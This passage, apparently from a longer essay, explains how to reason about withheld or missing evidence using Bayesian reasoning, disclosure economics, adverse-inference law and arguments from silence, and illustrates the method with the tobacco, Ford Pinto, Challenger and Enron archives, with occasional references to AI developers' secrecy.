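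If the company declines to answer ten questions about the warning because of one instruction from its lawyers, the ten refusals are a single piece of evidence. The ratio of 1.19 then applies only once, raising the probability from 30% to about 34%. Applying it ten times would raise the probability to about 70%.

### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that a company with good news would never stay silent. In a simple example, every AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and developers can publish their scores for free but cannot fake them. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 50, so developers that scored above 50 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers scored below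 50 and assume an average of 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and customers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

The process stops early if disclosure itself harms whoever discloses, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing a score does a developer as much harm as losing 20 points, perhaps because the details would help rivals. Every developer that scored below 40 then does better by staying silent. Customers assume the silent developers scored 20 on average, so a developer that scored 35 would gain 15 points by publishing and lose 20. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could accelerate other developers, which is a harm of this kind, as is losing legal privilege.

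Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but a quarter of developers never ran the safety test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers that scored below about 33 can then hide among them. Half of the silent developers have a bad score and half have none, and customers cannot tell them apart. Having no score may also be a failure if the developer had a duty to run the test, but a different one from hiding a bad result. In the case of the 400 orders, a company that had never received a warning would find it hard to prove that.

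People are not always as sceptical of silence as they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

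Senders in the game always had information and could disclose it for free, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, so receivers should have assumed the worst when a sender stayed silent. That assumption would often be too harsh for a real company, which may stay silent for legal reasons or to keep information from rivals. But the public rarely learns what a silent developer was hiding, so experience is unlikely to correct either too much suspicion or too little. Outside the laboratory, readers may not notice that a test result is missing.

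### What courts let juries infer

An adverse inference is a conclusion that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have counted against that party. Judges have had to decide when jurors may draw one, and the American rules depend on what the party did.

| What the party did | May jurors in a civil case presume the worst? |
|---|---|
| Destroyed electronic records to keep them from an opponent | Yes, and the judge may require them to |
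| Lost electronic records through carelessness | No, but the judge can repair the harm in other ways |
| Refused to testify for fear of self-incrimination | Yes, if there is other evidence |
| Kept legal advice private | Usually no |

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015, governs lost electronic records. The rule applies when a party should have kept the records for a lawsuit, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot replace them (*Amended Rule 37(e)*, 2017). If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Several federal appeals courts had previously allowed this presumption for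 mere negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), and the change does not affect physical evidence.

Judges therefore look at why someone deleted the records. In one case they found the necessary intent because a person with long experience in IT had deleted large amounts of data without a credible explanation. In another they did not, because the company had followed its routine policy on old documents. This fits Bayes' rule, since innocent companies often delete old files on schedule but seldom wipe a particular set just after learning of a lawsuit. OpenAI's deletion of its datasets of pirated books would not be enough on its own to prove intent. The authors suing OpenAI would have to show that the company already had reason to expect a lawsuit and wanted to keep the datasets out of it.

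The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) concerned a Rhode Island prisoner whom officers had accused of inciting a disturbance. They told him he could stay silent but that they would hold his silence against him. He said nothing and got 30 days in punitive segregation. The Court allowed this, and noted that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid adverse inferences in civil cases when someone refuses to respond to evidence against them. The prison could not have punished him for silence alone, but it also had written reports of what he had done, which he had received the day before the hearing. The Court also recalled that its general test for silence in the face of an accusation is whether it would have been "natural under the circumstances to object".

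In criminal trials, jurors are not allowed to infer guilt from a defendant's silence. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) traces this rule to a 1965 decision, in which the Court reasoned that the inference would penalize defendants for using a constitutional right. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in the prisoner's case, argued for the same protection there. He pointed out that innocent people also stay silent, because they fear that ambiguous facts will connect them with a crime.

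Executives can invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, though their companies cannot. In civil cases, jurors may draw adverse inferences when a party invokes it. *Nonparty Adverse Inferences* describes lower courts extending this rule to witnesses who are not parties, so an executive's refusal to testify may count against a party such as the executive's employer.

Courts treat legal advice differently. In *Knorr-Bremse Systeme Fuer Nutzfahrzeuge v. Dana* (2004), the owner of a truck-brake patent had sued Dana and its partner Haldex. Haldex withheld its lawyers' opinion on the patent, and the trial judge inferred that the opinion was unfavourable. On appeal, the Federal Circuit overruled its own precedents and forbade the inference, to protect full and frank communication between clients and lawyers (Emanuel, 2004, *No Adverse Inference from Invocation of Privilege*).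 Congress later wrote the rule into patent law.

Most courts take the same view in other kinds of case, according to McGuireWoods' *Federal Circuit Court of Appeals Strengthens the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2004). California is strict about it. Servais and Ciernia, in *No Adverse Inferences May be Drawn from a Refusal to Disclose*, describe a lawsuit in which an employee who claimed to have lost a job for whistleblowing won substantial damages. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2020 because the employee's lawyer had repeatedly asked the employer's witnesses why they had sought legal advice. The law firm Severson points out that the employer could have answered the insinuation only by revealing privileged messages. Massachusetts is an exception. A model instruction there, *Adverse Inference Regarding Attorney-Client Privilege* (2022), allows but does not require civil jurors to conclude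 that privileged messages were unfavourable.

The majority rule against drawing an adverse inference from a privilege claim rests mainly on the policy behind the privilege, which does not bind an analyst who is only trying to work out what happened. But the inference is also weak as evidence. WilmerHale's *Knorr-Bremse* explains that a company may withhold even a favourable opinion because producing it can waive privilege over other messages. Innocent companies therefore claim privilege nearly as often as guilty ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An analyst should end up close to the courts' position and infer little from the claim, but a judge who forbids the inference has not found that the withheld message was harmless.

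### When a missing record means something

Sometimes an expected document has not turned up, even though nobody has refused to release it. Historians who conclude from such a gap that an event never happened are making an argument from silence. The philosopher Timothy McGrew analyzed such arguments in 2014. According to Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, McGrew thought historians should estimate three probabilities: that an author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record would have survived and come to historians' attention.

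Multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions gives roughly the chance that historians would have a record of the event if it had happened. If each is 90%, finding no record raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, that probability stays below 60%. An argument from silence therefore needs all three conditions to be very likely.

How much an unsuccessful search for evidence tells us depends on who searched. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that somebody warned the executive, that such a warning would have had a 90% chance of being in writing, and that a written warning would have had a 90% chance of surviving. A journalist who can read only public documents might have a 5% chance of finding a surviving message, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a warning from 30% to 29%. A regulator that has searched the company's servers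 might have had a 95% chance of finding it, so finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. Both could truthfully say that they had found no evidence of a warning. Delaware judges reason like the regulator when they treat a topic's absence from board minutes as a sign that the board never discussed it.

Intermediaries weaken the argument further. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's work is lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read it and did not report any mention of them. The argument works only if Papias would have noticed and recorded the two Gospels, Eusebius would have noticed and recorded Papias's mention of them, and both records would have survived. If each of these six conditions has a 60% probability, the argument has almost no force.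 Outsiders who rely on a company's published summary of an internal review face the same problem. A warning may be missing from the summary because nobody sent one, because the reviewers never saw it, or because someone left it out.

Archaeologists trust absence of evidence more than historians do. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, explains that settled people leave so much durable rubbish behind that a careful dig will probably find some. Suppose every inhabited site contains such remains, 10% of uninhabited sites contain stray ones, and a dig detects remains 80% of the time when they are there. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 in favour of the site having been uninhabited. A surface survey might detect remains only 20% of the time, which would lower the ratio to about 1.2.

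An event's absence from a complete automatic log is stronger evidence that it didn't happen than its absence from e-mails. A computer set to record every command does so whether or not anyone thinks the command important, so if a complete log shows no switch to a backup address, there probably was none. In e-mails, people write down what seems worth writing, and may avoid writing what could embarrass them. Somebody may therefore have given a warning in person even if no e-mail contains one.

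### What leaks and departures add

Leaks reveal documents that would otherwise stay hidden, but the leaker chooses which ones. Stephen Hess, who studied leaks by American officials in the 1980s, found that their motives included vanity, grudges, friendship with reporters and attempts to change a policy, as well as a wish to expose wrongdoing. A leaker with a grudge may still supply genuine documents, but will probably leave out those that make the company look good.

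What a leaked document shows also depends on how many the leaker had to choose from. Suppose that even at a careful company, one e-mail in 200 sounds appalling out of context. A leaker who has copied 1,000 at random has a better than 99% chance of holding at least one of these. One appalling e-mail is therefore poor evidence about a company's culture, because a leaker could find one at almost any company, but it can still be excellent evidence of a particular fact. A genuine copy of the warning to the executive would prove that somebody sent it, whatever the leaker's motive.

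Several reports may come from one person. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nearly all their information came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. If one anonymous source triples the odds that a warning was given, the probability rises from 30% to 56%. A second, equally good independent source would raise it to 79%, but a second newspaper that had spoken to the same person would leave it at 56%. Reporters who promise anonymity often can't tell readers whether they share a source. An analyst can look for shared phrases or mistakes, and should count the reports as one unless there is reason to think they are separate.

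The silence of former OpenAI employees has been somewhat more informative since the company stopped enforcing its non-disparagement terms in 2024, although they may still keep quiet to protect a career or a friendship. A burst of resignations from one safety team is stronger evidence of a problem if the rate is well above normal for such teams. Even then, the staff may have left because a rival offered them more money.

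The most scrutinized developer can look like the worst one. Suppose 40% of safety failures become public at a famous developer with thousands of former employees and a dozen lawsuits, while 5% do at an obscure one that nobody has sued. If the famous developer has 10 failures and the obscure one has 30, the public hears of about four at the first and one or two at the second. The copyright litigation gave outsiders sworn testimony about OpenAI's deleted datasets. A developer that had done the same thing but was never sued might have kept it private.

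Some leaks and lawsuits still deserve weight, because bad conduct is one of their causes. Comparisons between developers are fairer when they use information that all of them have to provide, such as the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires from the largest ones.

### Giving a range instead of a guess

An analyst who knows how many records are missing can calculate the best and worst cases for what they contain. The economist Charles Manski developed this method for surveys and other studies with incomplete data. Suppose a developer has held 20 safety reviews and outsiders have seen the records of 12. In three of those 12, managers overrode a reviewer's objection. The other eight records are confidential, so managers overrode objections in at least three and at most 11 of the 20 reviews.

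Managers overrode objections in 3 of the 12 visible reviews, and may have done so in none of the eight hidden reviews or in all of them. The true rate is therefore between 3/20 and 11/20, or 15% and 55%. Using the visible rate of 25% as the estimate for all 20 reviews assumes that the hidden ones resemble the visible ones. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the reviews are hidden, so only more records or a further assumption can narrow it.

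The right assumption depends on who chose the 12 records. If a leaker looking for scandal chose them, the hidden reviews are probably no worse than the visible ones, and the range becomes 15% to 25%. If the company chose them for publication, the hidden reviews are probably no better, and the range becomes 25% to 55%. An analyst who uses either assumption should also give the full range for readers who reject it.

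A similar calculation helps with a single event, such as the warning to the executive. The earlier figure of 34% relied on guesses about the probability of a warning before the refusal and how often unwarned companies refuse. Suppose the prior probability could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and the refusal rate for unwarned companies anywhere from 50% to 95%. If warned companies still refuse 95% of the time, the probability of a warning after the refusal is between 20% and 56%. At the low end the refusal leaves the probability unchanged, while at the high end a warning is more likely than not. Publishing only the 34% would hide how much it depends on the two guesses.

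## How opened archives changed the verdict on corporate scandals

Outsiders who estimate what a sealed file contains seldom learn whether they were right. In a few old scandals, though, a leak, a lawsuit or a public inquiry opened the files, and historians could compare the first public verdict with a much fuller record. Some companies' leaders turned out to be guiltier than people had thought, and others less guilty.

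### What the tobacco companies knew

By the mid-1960s scientists had established that smoking causes lung cancer, so outsiders could judge the tobacco companies' causal responsibility without seeing any internal files, but they could not tell what the companies' leaders believed. In 1954 most of the big American manufacturers had published an advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to support research. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Many people distrusted them by then, but a juror could still think the companies sincerely doubted the evidence and smokers had chosen to take a known risk. The industry had never paid damages to a smoker who sued.

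The first big leak came the following month. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that was sorting the papers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages. About 4,000 of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, from a sender calling himself "Mr. Butts". The company sued to get them back and lost, and in 1995 the university put them online. The pages included a 1963 memo by the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, who wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

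The memo shows that the company's top lawyer had privately accepted what the company went on denying in public. It doesn't prove what different executives believed 31 years later. Williams had also chosen which pages to copy, so the leak could not show how typical they were, or whether other companies' files were similar.

Minnesota's lawsuit largely answered both questions. The state and a health insurer sued the main cigarette manufacturers in 1994, and their lawyers obtained roughly 35 million pages. The companies withheld many more documents as privileged, but the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of these. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in April 1998, and a congressional committee put the documents on the internet. Settlements with the states later that year required the companies to keep their litigation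 documents open to the public, and anyone can now search more than 14 million of them in an online library.

The privileged papers mattered because the industry's lawyers had done more than give legal advice. They had helped choose which scientific research the industry funded, and had tried to keep awkward results privileged by having them sent through lawyers. An outsider in 1990 could have seen that the companies claimed privilege over scientific work, but not what they were hiding.

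In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009. The explanation for the companies' conduct had thus changed from stubbornness, or perhaps wishful thinking, to deliberate deception directed from the top. But her judgment was against companies in a civil case, so it didn't settle how much blame each executive deserved.

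### The Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto, a small car, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it against bolts that punctured it. Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones in 1977, made the car notorious. It reported that Ford had found the defect in crash tests before the car went on sale, and had gone ahead because the factory tooling was already under way. Dowie blamed top officials, especially Lee Iacocca, who had allowed just under 25 months to develop the car instead of the usual 43. The article put burn deaths at 500 or more.

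Its most damaging exhibit was a seven-page Ford memo that weighed the cost of preventing fuel leaks against the value of the lives it would save:

cost: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

benefit: (180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 serious burns × $67,000) + (2,100 burned vehicles × $700) = $49.5 million

Readers concluded that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let its customers burn. In February 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, whom a Pinto fire had disfigured at 13. The judge cut this to $3.5 million. Ford recalled the car that summer. After three young women died in a Pinto in Indiana, prosecutors charged the company itself with reckless homicide. According to Epstein, a law professor writing in 1980, there was steady hostile publicity before the trial, which the court moved some fifty miles to escape local prejudice.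 The jury acquitted Ford. *Corporate Homicide* (1980), a study in the Law & Society Review, examined how people had come to treat such corporate conduct as a killing.

The first verdict was itself based on leaked files. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), lawyers preparing cases against Ford gave information to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, which passed it to Dowie. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, later said he was another major source for Dowie's article. Copp also testified for the plaintiffs in the Grimshaw trial. A reader of both the article and the trial reports might therefore have taken them for independent sources, although Copp had supplied part of what they agreed on.

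The law professor Gary Schwartz reexamined the trial record and the memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the federal safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered all new cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, not just Ford's. It wasn't about rear-end collisions, and it was written too late to influence the design of the Pinto, which had already been on sale for years.

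Careful readers could have worked some of this out from the original article. Mother Jones reported that Ford released the Pinto for production in August 1970, that the $200,000 figure came from a regulator's 1972 report, and that Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year, far fewer than 12.5 million. Dowie had mainly used the memo to explain why Ford resisted a safety standard for eight years, but others who retold the story treated it as the reason for the car's design. A handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, sets out the memo's costs and then states that "on this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto". Diane Vaughan, the sociologist behind the "normalization of deviance", made the same mistake seven years after Schwartz's article, when a footnote in her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* described the memo as Ford's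 calculation of the cost of redesigning the car.

The estimated death toll also fell. Schwartz noted that the regulator knew of 38 cases in which a Pinto hit from behind had leaked fuel or caught fire, and that 27 people had died in them. The regulator may have missed some cases, but its register of fatal accidents, begun in 1975, listed only 17 deaths in Pinto rear-end collisions with fire over two and a half years, including any caused by the impact alone. Even if the regulator had missed as many deaths as it found, the total would have been about a tenth of Dowie's lower figure.

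*Polishing up the Pinto* also collects Schwartz's comparisons with other cars.

| Measure | Pinto | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents with fire, per million cars a year | 7.0 | 7.3 for small cars, 6.8 for all vehicles |
| Rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire, 1975–80 | 2.74 | 2.24 for other small cars |
| Deaths in all accidents, 1975 | 8.7% below average | Average for subcompacts |
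| Deaths in all accidents, 1976 | 4.7% below average | Average for subcompacts |

The Pinto was therefore about as safe as other small cars overall, but seems to have been somewhat worse in the kind of accident that made it famous. That difference is uncertain. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and this makes the Pinto look worse. But the later figures include Pintos that Ford had already modified, which makes the model look better.

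Schwartz corrected the facts about the memo, and Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, went further. Using original documents and new interviews, they argued that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. In their account, the car was a routine outcome of how separate parts of the company worked. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the person who weighed lives against dollars, because nobody did.

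Dennis Gioia's career at Ford gives some support to this view. He described himself as a long-haired "Child of the 1960s" and went to work for Ford although he thought that business treated society with disdain. He became the company's recall coordinator, and NPR (2020) reports that he voted twice to keep the Pinto on the road. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia explains his conduct through "scripts", the mental routines that people use to handle familiar work. Reports of burning Pintos came in among many other reports of failed parts, and they did not fit his idea of a problem that called for a recall. Gioia wrote this years later and had a reason to prefer a kind explanation, but he still asks whether his actions were moral, even though he thinks they were legal and probably met the ethical standards of the time.

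Ford still bears a good deal of blame after these corrections. Schwartz thought that a stronger bumper, a smooth axle housing and extra bracing would have made the car appreciably safer for about $9. He also thought Ford probably turned them down mainly because of the cost, knowing that more people might die. In April 1971 Ford's product managers discussed a second, less famous document, which recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective tank linings that cost $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save the company $20.9 million. This is good evidence of why Ford was slow to improve the Pinto, though it can't explain the original design because the car was already on sale.

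In 1981 the appeals court in Grimshaw's case relied on that report and called the conduct of Ford's management "reprehensible in the extreme". Schwartz warned against treating the court's opinion as neutral history, because a court reviewing a jury's verdict must read the evidence in the winner's favour. The court did not mention Ford's main defence, that the other car was travelling at over 50 miles an hour, a speed at which even the best fuel systems of the time might have failed.

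Ford's defenders could also point out that most small cars of the period would have failed the test on which the regulator based the recall. One of Lee and Ermann's interviewees replied that a shoplifter isn't excused by having friends who stole and went unpunished. The interviewee was right about culpability, since a common practice can still be a bad one, but the comparison with other cars does undermine the claim that Ford was uniquely wicked. After the archives opened, Ford looked like a company that gave safety too little weight when money was tight, much as its competitors did.

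### Challenger and the rules that nobody broke

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters on an unusually cold morning. A presidential commission, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, held televised hearings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, testified that they had argued the night before against launching. The commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed and criticized managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for keeping the O-ring problem from their superiors.

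In the simpler public version of the story, NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule, so they ignored their engineers and knowingly broke the rules on reporting safety concerns. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the benefits of breaking a rule against the likely penalty. There is little evidence that such calculation is typical, though people readily assume it. She cites one researcher who examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of pros and cons in only two.

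The commission's papers went to the National Archives, where researchers could read more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and over 9,000 pages of sworn depositions. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that Vaughan spent some nine years on the resulting book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the papers to reconstruct, in order, every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards, with the information people had at the time.

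NASA's own procedure manuals changed the verdict. When Vaughan compared them with what the managers had done, she found that the actions the commission had treated as violations followed the rules. For example, "waiving" a launch constraint sounds like brushing a safety rule aside, but a waiver was an official procedure with its own paperwork. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

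Her alternative explanation is the normalization of deviance. Shuttles often came back with damaged boosters. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a sign of higher risk, then found and fixed a local cause and classified the remaining risk as acceptable. The next flight was usually fine, which seemed to prove them right. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which had predicted no damage at all. Through a series of steps that each looked reasonable, NASA came to fly with a fault that would have alarmed everyone had it appeared all at once. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits the book with popularizing the idea, which investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident took up in 2003.

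Two conditions kept the process going. Budget cuts had made NASA depend on frequent flights, so a long pause for tests seemed out of the question. And people outside the booster team could not easily see the trend, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The shuttle had some 60 million parts, and senior reviewers relied mostly on what each team told them about its own parts. Structural secrecy is easy to confuse with a cover-up because both leave senior people uninformed, but it does not require anyone to hide anything.

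The teleconference on the eve of the launch looks different in this account. Thirty-four people took part from three places, without video. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA's managers found mistakes in them and attacked them harshly. Thiokol's representatives then went off the line to confer. Their senior managers overruled the engineers, and Thiokol came back recommending launch. The people at the two NASA sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had been expecting the launch to be called off.

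Critics of the book reply that this complexity obscures the most important fact, that Thiokol's managers went ahead against strong opposition from the two engineers who knew most about the O-rings, one of whom was Roger Boisjoly. In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican (2020) treat the unclear relationship between individual and organizational responsibility as the underlying problem in the case, and they want to preserve a place for individual responsibility. Some reviewers also complain that if culture and structure made the disaster inevitable, nobody could have prevented it, and so nobody is to blame.

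Vaughan writes that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", but thinks that punishing individuals won't stop their successors from making the same choices in the same circumstances. She also traces part of the cause to Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders, who had promised cheap and routine space flight. The phrase "mistake, not misconduct" means only that managers broke no rules and intended no harm. They may still have been negligent, since a manager can be negligent while following every rule.

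Her evidence can also help assign blame more precisely. If NASA's managers did not know that the engineers still objected, it is harder to condemn them for ignoring the objections. Thiokol's senior managers did know, and they reversed the recommendation. The faulty charts partly excuse them, although the data for a convincing chart existed. After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers plotted damage against temperature for all the flights and found a clear link with cold. The archive therefore cleared NASA's managers of one serious charge but left the case against Thiokol's managers much as it was after the hearings.

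### Enron's own report

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million. Early reports focused on its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who had set up and run partnerships that traded with Enron and hid its losses. In October the board had appointed a special committee to investigate those partnerships. William Powers, the dean of a Texas law school, joined the board to lead the committee. Its lawyers came from the firm now called WilmerHale, which later reviewed OpenAI's board crisis.

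Enron's board, unlike OpenAI's, published its report in full. The Powers report of February 2002 found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and it attributed the collapse to "failures at many levels and by many people". It criticized the board, the auditors at Arthur Andersen, the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. But it faulted Lay and Skilling mainly for approving a bad arrangement and then failing to supervise it, which is a finding about role responsibility. Fastow was the only top executive it portrayed as a major wrongdoer.

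The Powers Report was candid, and later investigators found it useful, but the committee's terms of reference shaped its verdict. The board had asked about Fastow's partnerships, so the committee said little about the rest of Enron's accounts. It couldn't compel anyone to testify, and it had only limited access to Andersen. One of its three members had chaired the board committee that was supposed to review the partnerships.

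Later inquiries had stronger powers and a wider scope. A court-appointed examiner, Neal Batson, could demand documents and testimony, and reported in 2003 that several large banks had knowingly helped Enron disguise its debts. Prosecutors could offer shorter sentences in return for evidence. After Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004, he told them that he and the chief accounting officer had initialled a handwritten list of secret promises that his partnerships would not lose money on deals with Enron. He also testified that Skilling had given him similar assurances in person, which Skilling denied.

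In May 2006 a jury convicted Skilling of 19 charges and Lay of all six he faced. It accepted that both men had lied to investors about the state of the whole company, not just the partnerships. Lay died before he could appeal, so the judge cancelled his conviction, as the law required. Much of the case rested on testimony from former colleagues who had admitted crimes and hoped for lighter sentences. The jury heard them cross-examined and believed them. Someone with only Enron's documents might not have reached the same conclusion, because the most incriminating conversations had never been written down.

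The Powers report was therefore fairly accurate about the matters it covered, but it gave a misleading impression of how much there was to investigate. A reader in 2002 could have noticed this from the committee's terms of reference. Before the archives open, readers of any commissioned report can likewise check which parts of the company the investigators had no instructions to examine.

### Archives that lawyers built

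Without lawsuits there would be no tobacco archive, and much less would be known about the Pinto. But lawyers ask for documents that might help them win. The tobacco plaintiffs wanted papers on health, addiction and advertising to the young, so the archive covers these subjects far better than the companies' ordinary business. It is likely to include an argument between two executives about cancer research, but may not include one about whether the company could afford to close a factory, even if the second argument would explain what those executives felt they could do.

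A library of 14 million documents, like a leaker's haul, is also bound to contain many remarks that look terrible out of context, so the number of damning quotations is weak evidence about the company. Yeaman's memo is strong evidence because he held a senior position, was stating the company's position rather than joking or speculating, and wrote when its scientists were reporting similar conclusions.

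Following one decision through the files in date order is slower than searching for phrases, but much safer. By doing this with the boosters, Vaughan came to see each waiver as one more step in a routine. She prefers such records to interviews because they show how a decision looked while people were making it, whereas witnesses reconstruct their reasons afterwards and may never have noticed some of the pressures on them. Her archive was slanted, however, because the commission had gathered papers about the boosters. Those papers document the engineers' work almost daily but show much less of the political bargains that she also blames.

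Some records stay closed even after a scandal seems fully exposed. In 2014, General Motors published a report by an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, on its failure to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Valukas interviewed more than 200 people and blamed incompetence and poor communication rather than a cover-up. Injured drivers asked for the interview notes, but a federal judge ruled in 2015 that the notes were privileged. The public could read his conclusions but not check them against what the witnesses had told him.

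### When companies own the history

Unless they are sued, most companies decide for themselves whether historians may see their files. A company may set conditions before granting a scholar access. It can also pay for a history of its own, and many such histories flatter the company.

The German media group Bertelsmann had long said that the Nazis closed it down in 1944 because it published forbidden religious books. After a researcher challenged this story in 1998, Bertelsmann appointed an independent commission under the historian Saul Friedländer and opened its archives. The commission reported in 2002 that the firm had been a major supplier of books to the German army and that its story of resistance was a legend. Bertelsmann accepted the findings and expressed regret.

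Volkswagen also paid for critical research on its use of forced labour under the Nazis, and for years employed a respected historian, Manfred Grieger, to run its archive. Grieger left in 2016 after publishing a critical review of a study that Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had commissioned about its own past. Dozens of German scholars protested, but Volkswagen denied that it had tried to restrict his work. The terms on which he left are private, so outsiders cannot be sure what happened.

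Readers can judge a commissioned history better by the conditions the historian worked under than by whether the historian was paid. Friedländer's commission could publish what it found, and most of the people responsible for the events were dead. An AI developer commissioning an account of last year's accident would have executives still in office and lawsuits pending. If the historian needs approval to publish, or if nobody else may examine the same files afterwards, readers cannot tell whether the account is fair or slanted in the developer's favour.

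### Historians as expert witnesses

Dozens of historians became paid witnesses in tobacco lawsuits. The companies' experts mostly testified that Americans had known for generations that smoking was dangerous, citing newspapers, school textbooks and opinion polls. The plaintiffs' experts, such as Robert Proctor and Allan Brandt, used the companies' internal documents to show what they knew and how they encouraged doubt.

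Both sides could be right on the facts, because the lawyers had asked them different questions. Many smokers had heard that cigarettes were bad for them, and the companies had also worked hard to make the evidence seem unsettled. Proctor complained that historians on the companies' side had often not looked at the industry's archives. If so, their testimony was weak evidence about the companies' good faith, however accurately it described what newspapers had reported.

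Taking a fee does not by itself discredit an expert. Litigation pays for months of reading that no university would fund, and opposing lawyers will look for every mistake. But cross-examination tests only the claims an expert makes, and it is less good at revealing documents that neither side wanted to mention. Legal pressure can also reach scholars who are not witnesses. In 2004 chemical companies facing a lawsuit subpoenaed the academics who had reviewed, for its publisher, a book by Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, historians who had studied the industry's papers. Markowitz was an expert for the plaintiff. Reviewers who expect such treatment may decline to judge controversial work.

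### Papers that no longer exist

An opened archive contains only the documents that survived. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson proposed removing research papers he called "deadwood" from the company's files and sending them abroad. In 2004 Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million for continuing to delete e-mails after she had ordered it to keep them. Arthur Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers in the autumn of 2001. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not properly told the jurors that a conviction required conscious wrongdoing.

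Companies also learn from one another's scandals. After the tobacco and Pinto cases, any competent lawyer would have told a client not to put a price on human life in a memo. A company that follows this advice may still make the same trade-off in conversation rather than in writing. The advice could also make decisions worse, because people who won't write down a product's risks may think about them less carefully. Schwartz saw a similar danger in the Pinto case, because the law encourages manufacturers to weigh costs against safety, but juries punish them for it when they see the calculation.

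Historians of the 2020s will have to work without messages that were automatically deleted. In 2023, a judge hearing a lawsuit by the games company Epic found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which by default were deleted after a day. The judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google. An archive from such a company will contain formal approvals and announcements but few of the informal exchanges in which people said what worried them.

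### Which way the verdict moves

Opening the files made tobacco executives and Enron's leaders look more culpable, but weakened the case that Ford or NASA had coldly decided to risk lives. So nobody can assume that a sealed file would show that a company was guilty or innocent.

Whether later evidence makes a verdict harsher or milder may depend partly on who supplied the first evidence. The tobacco companies and Enron's board had shaped the early accounts of their own conduct, and the later evidence was worse for their leaders. In the Pinto case, the early evidence came from people who were suing Ford, and the fuller record softened the verdict. Challenger fits less well because a public commission gathered the evidence, although most people knew the commission's work from dramatic televised testimony. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest discounting a first account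 where it favors its source's interests, and then looking for dull documents, such as procedure manuals and rejected designs, that neither side had a reason to publicize.

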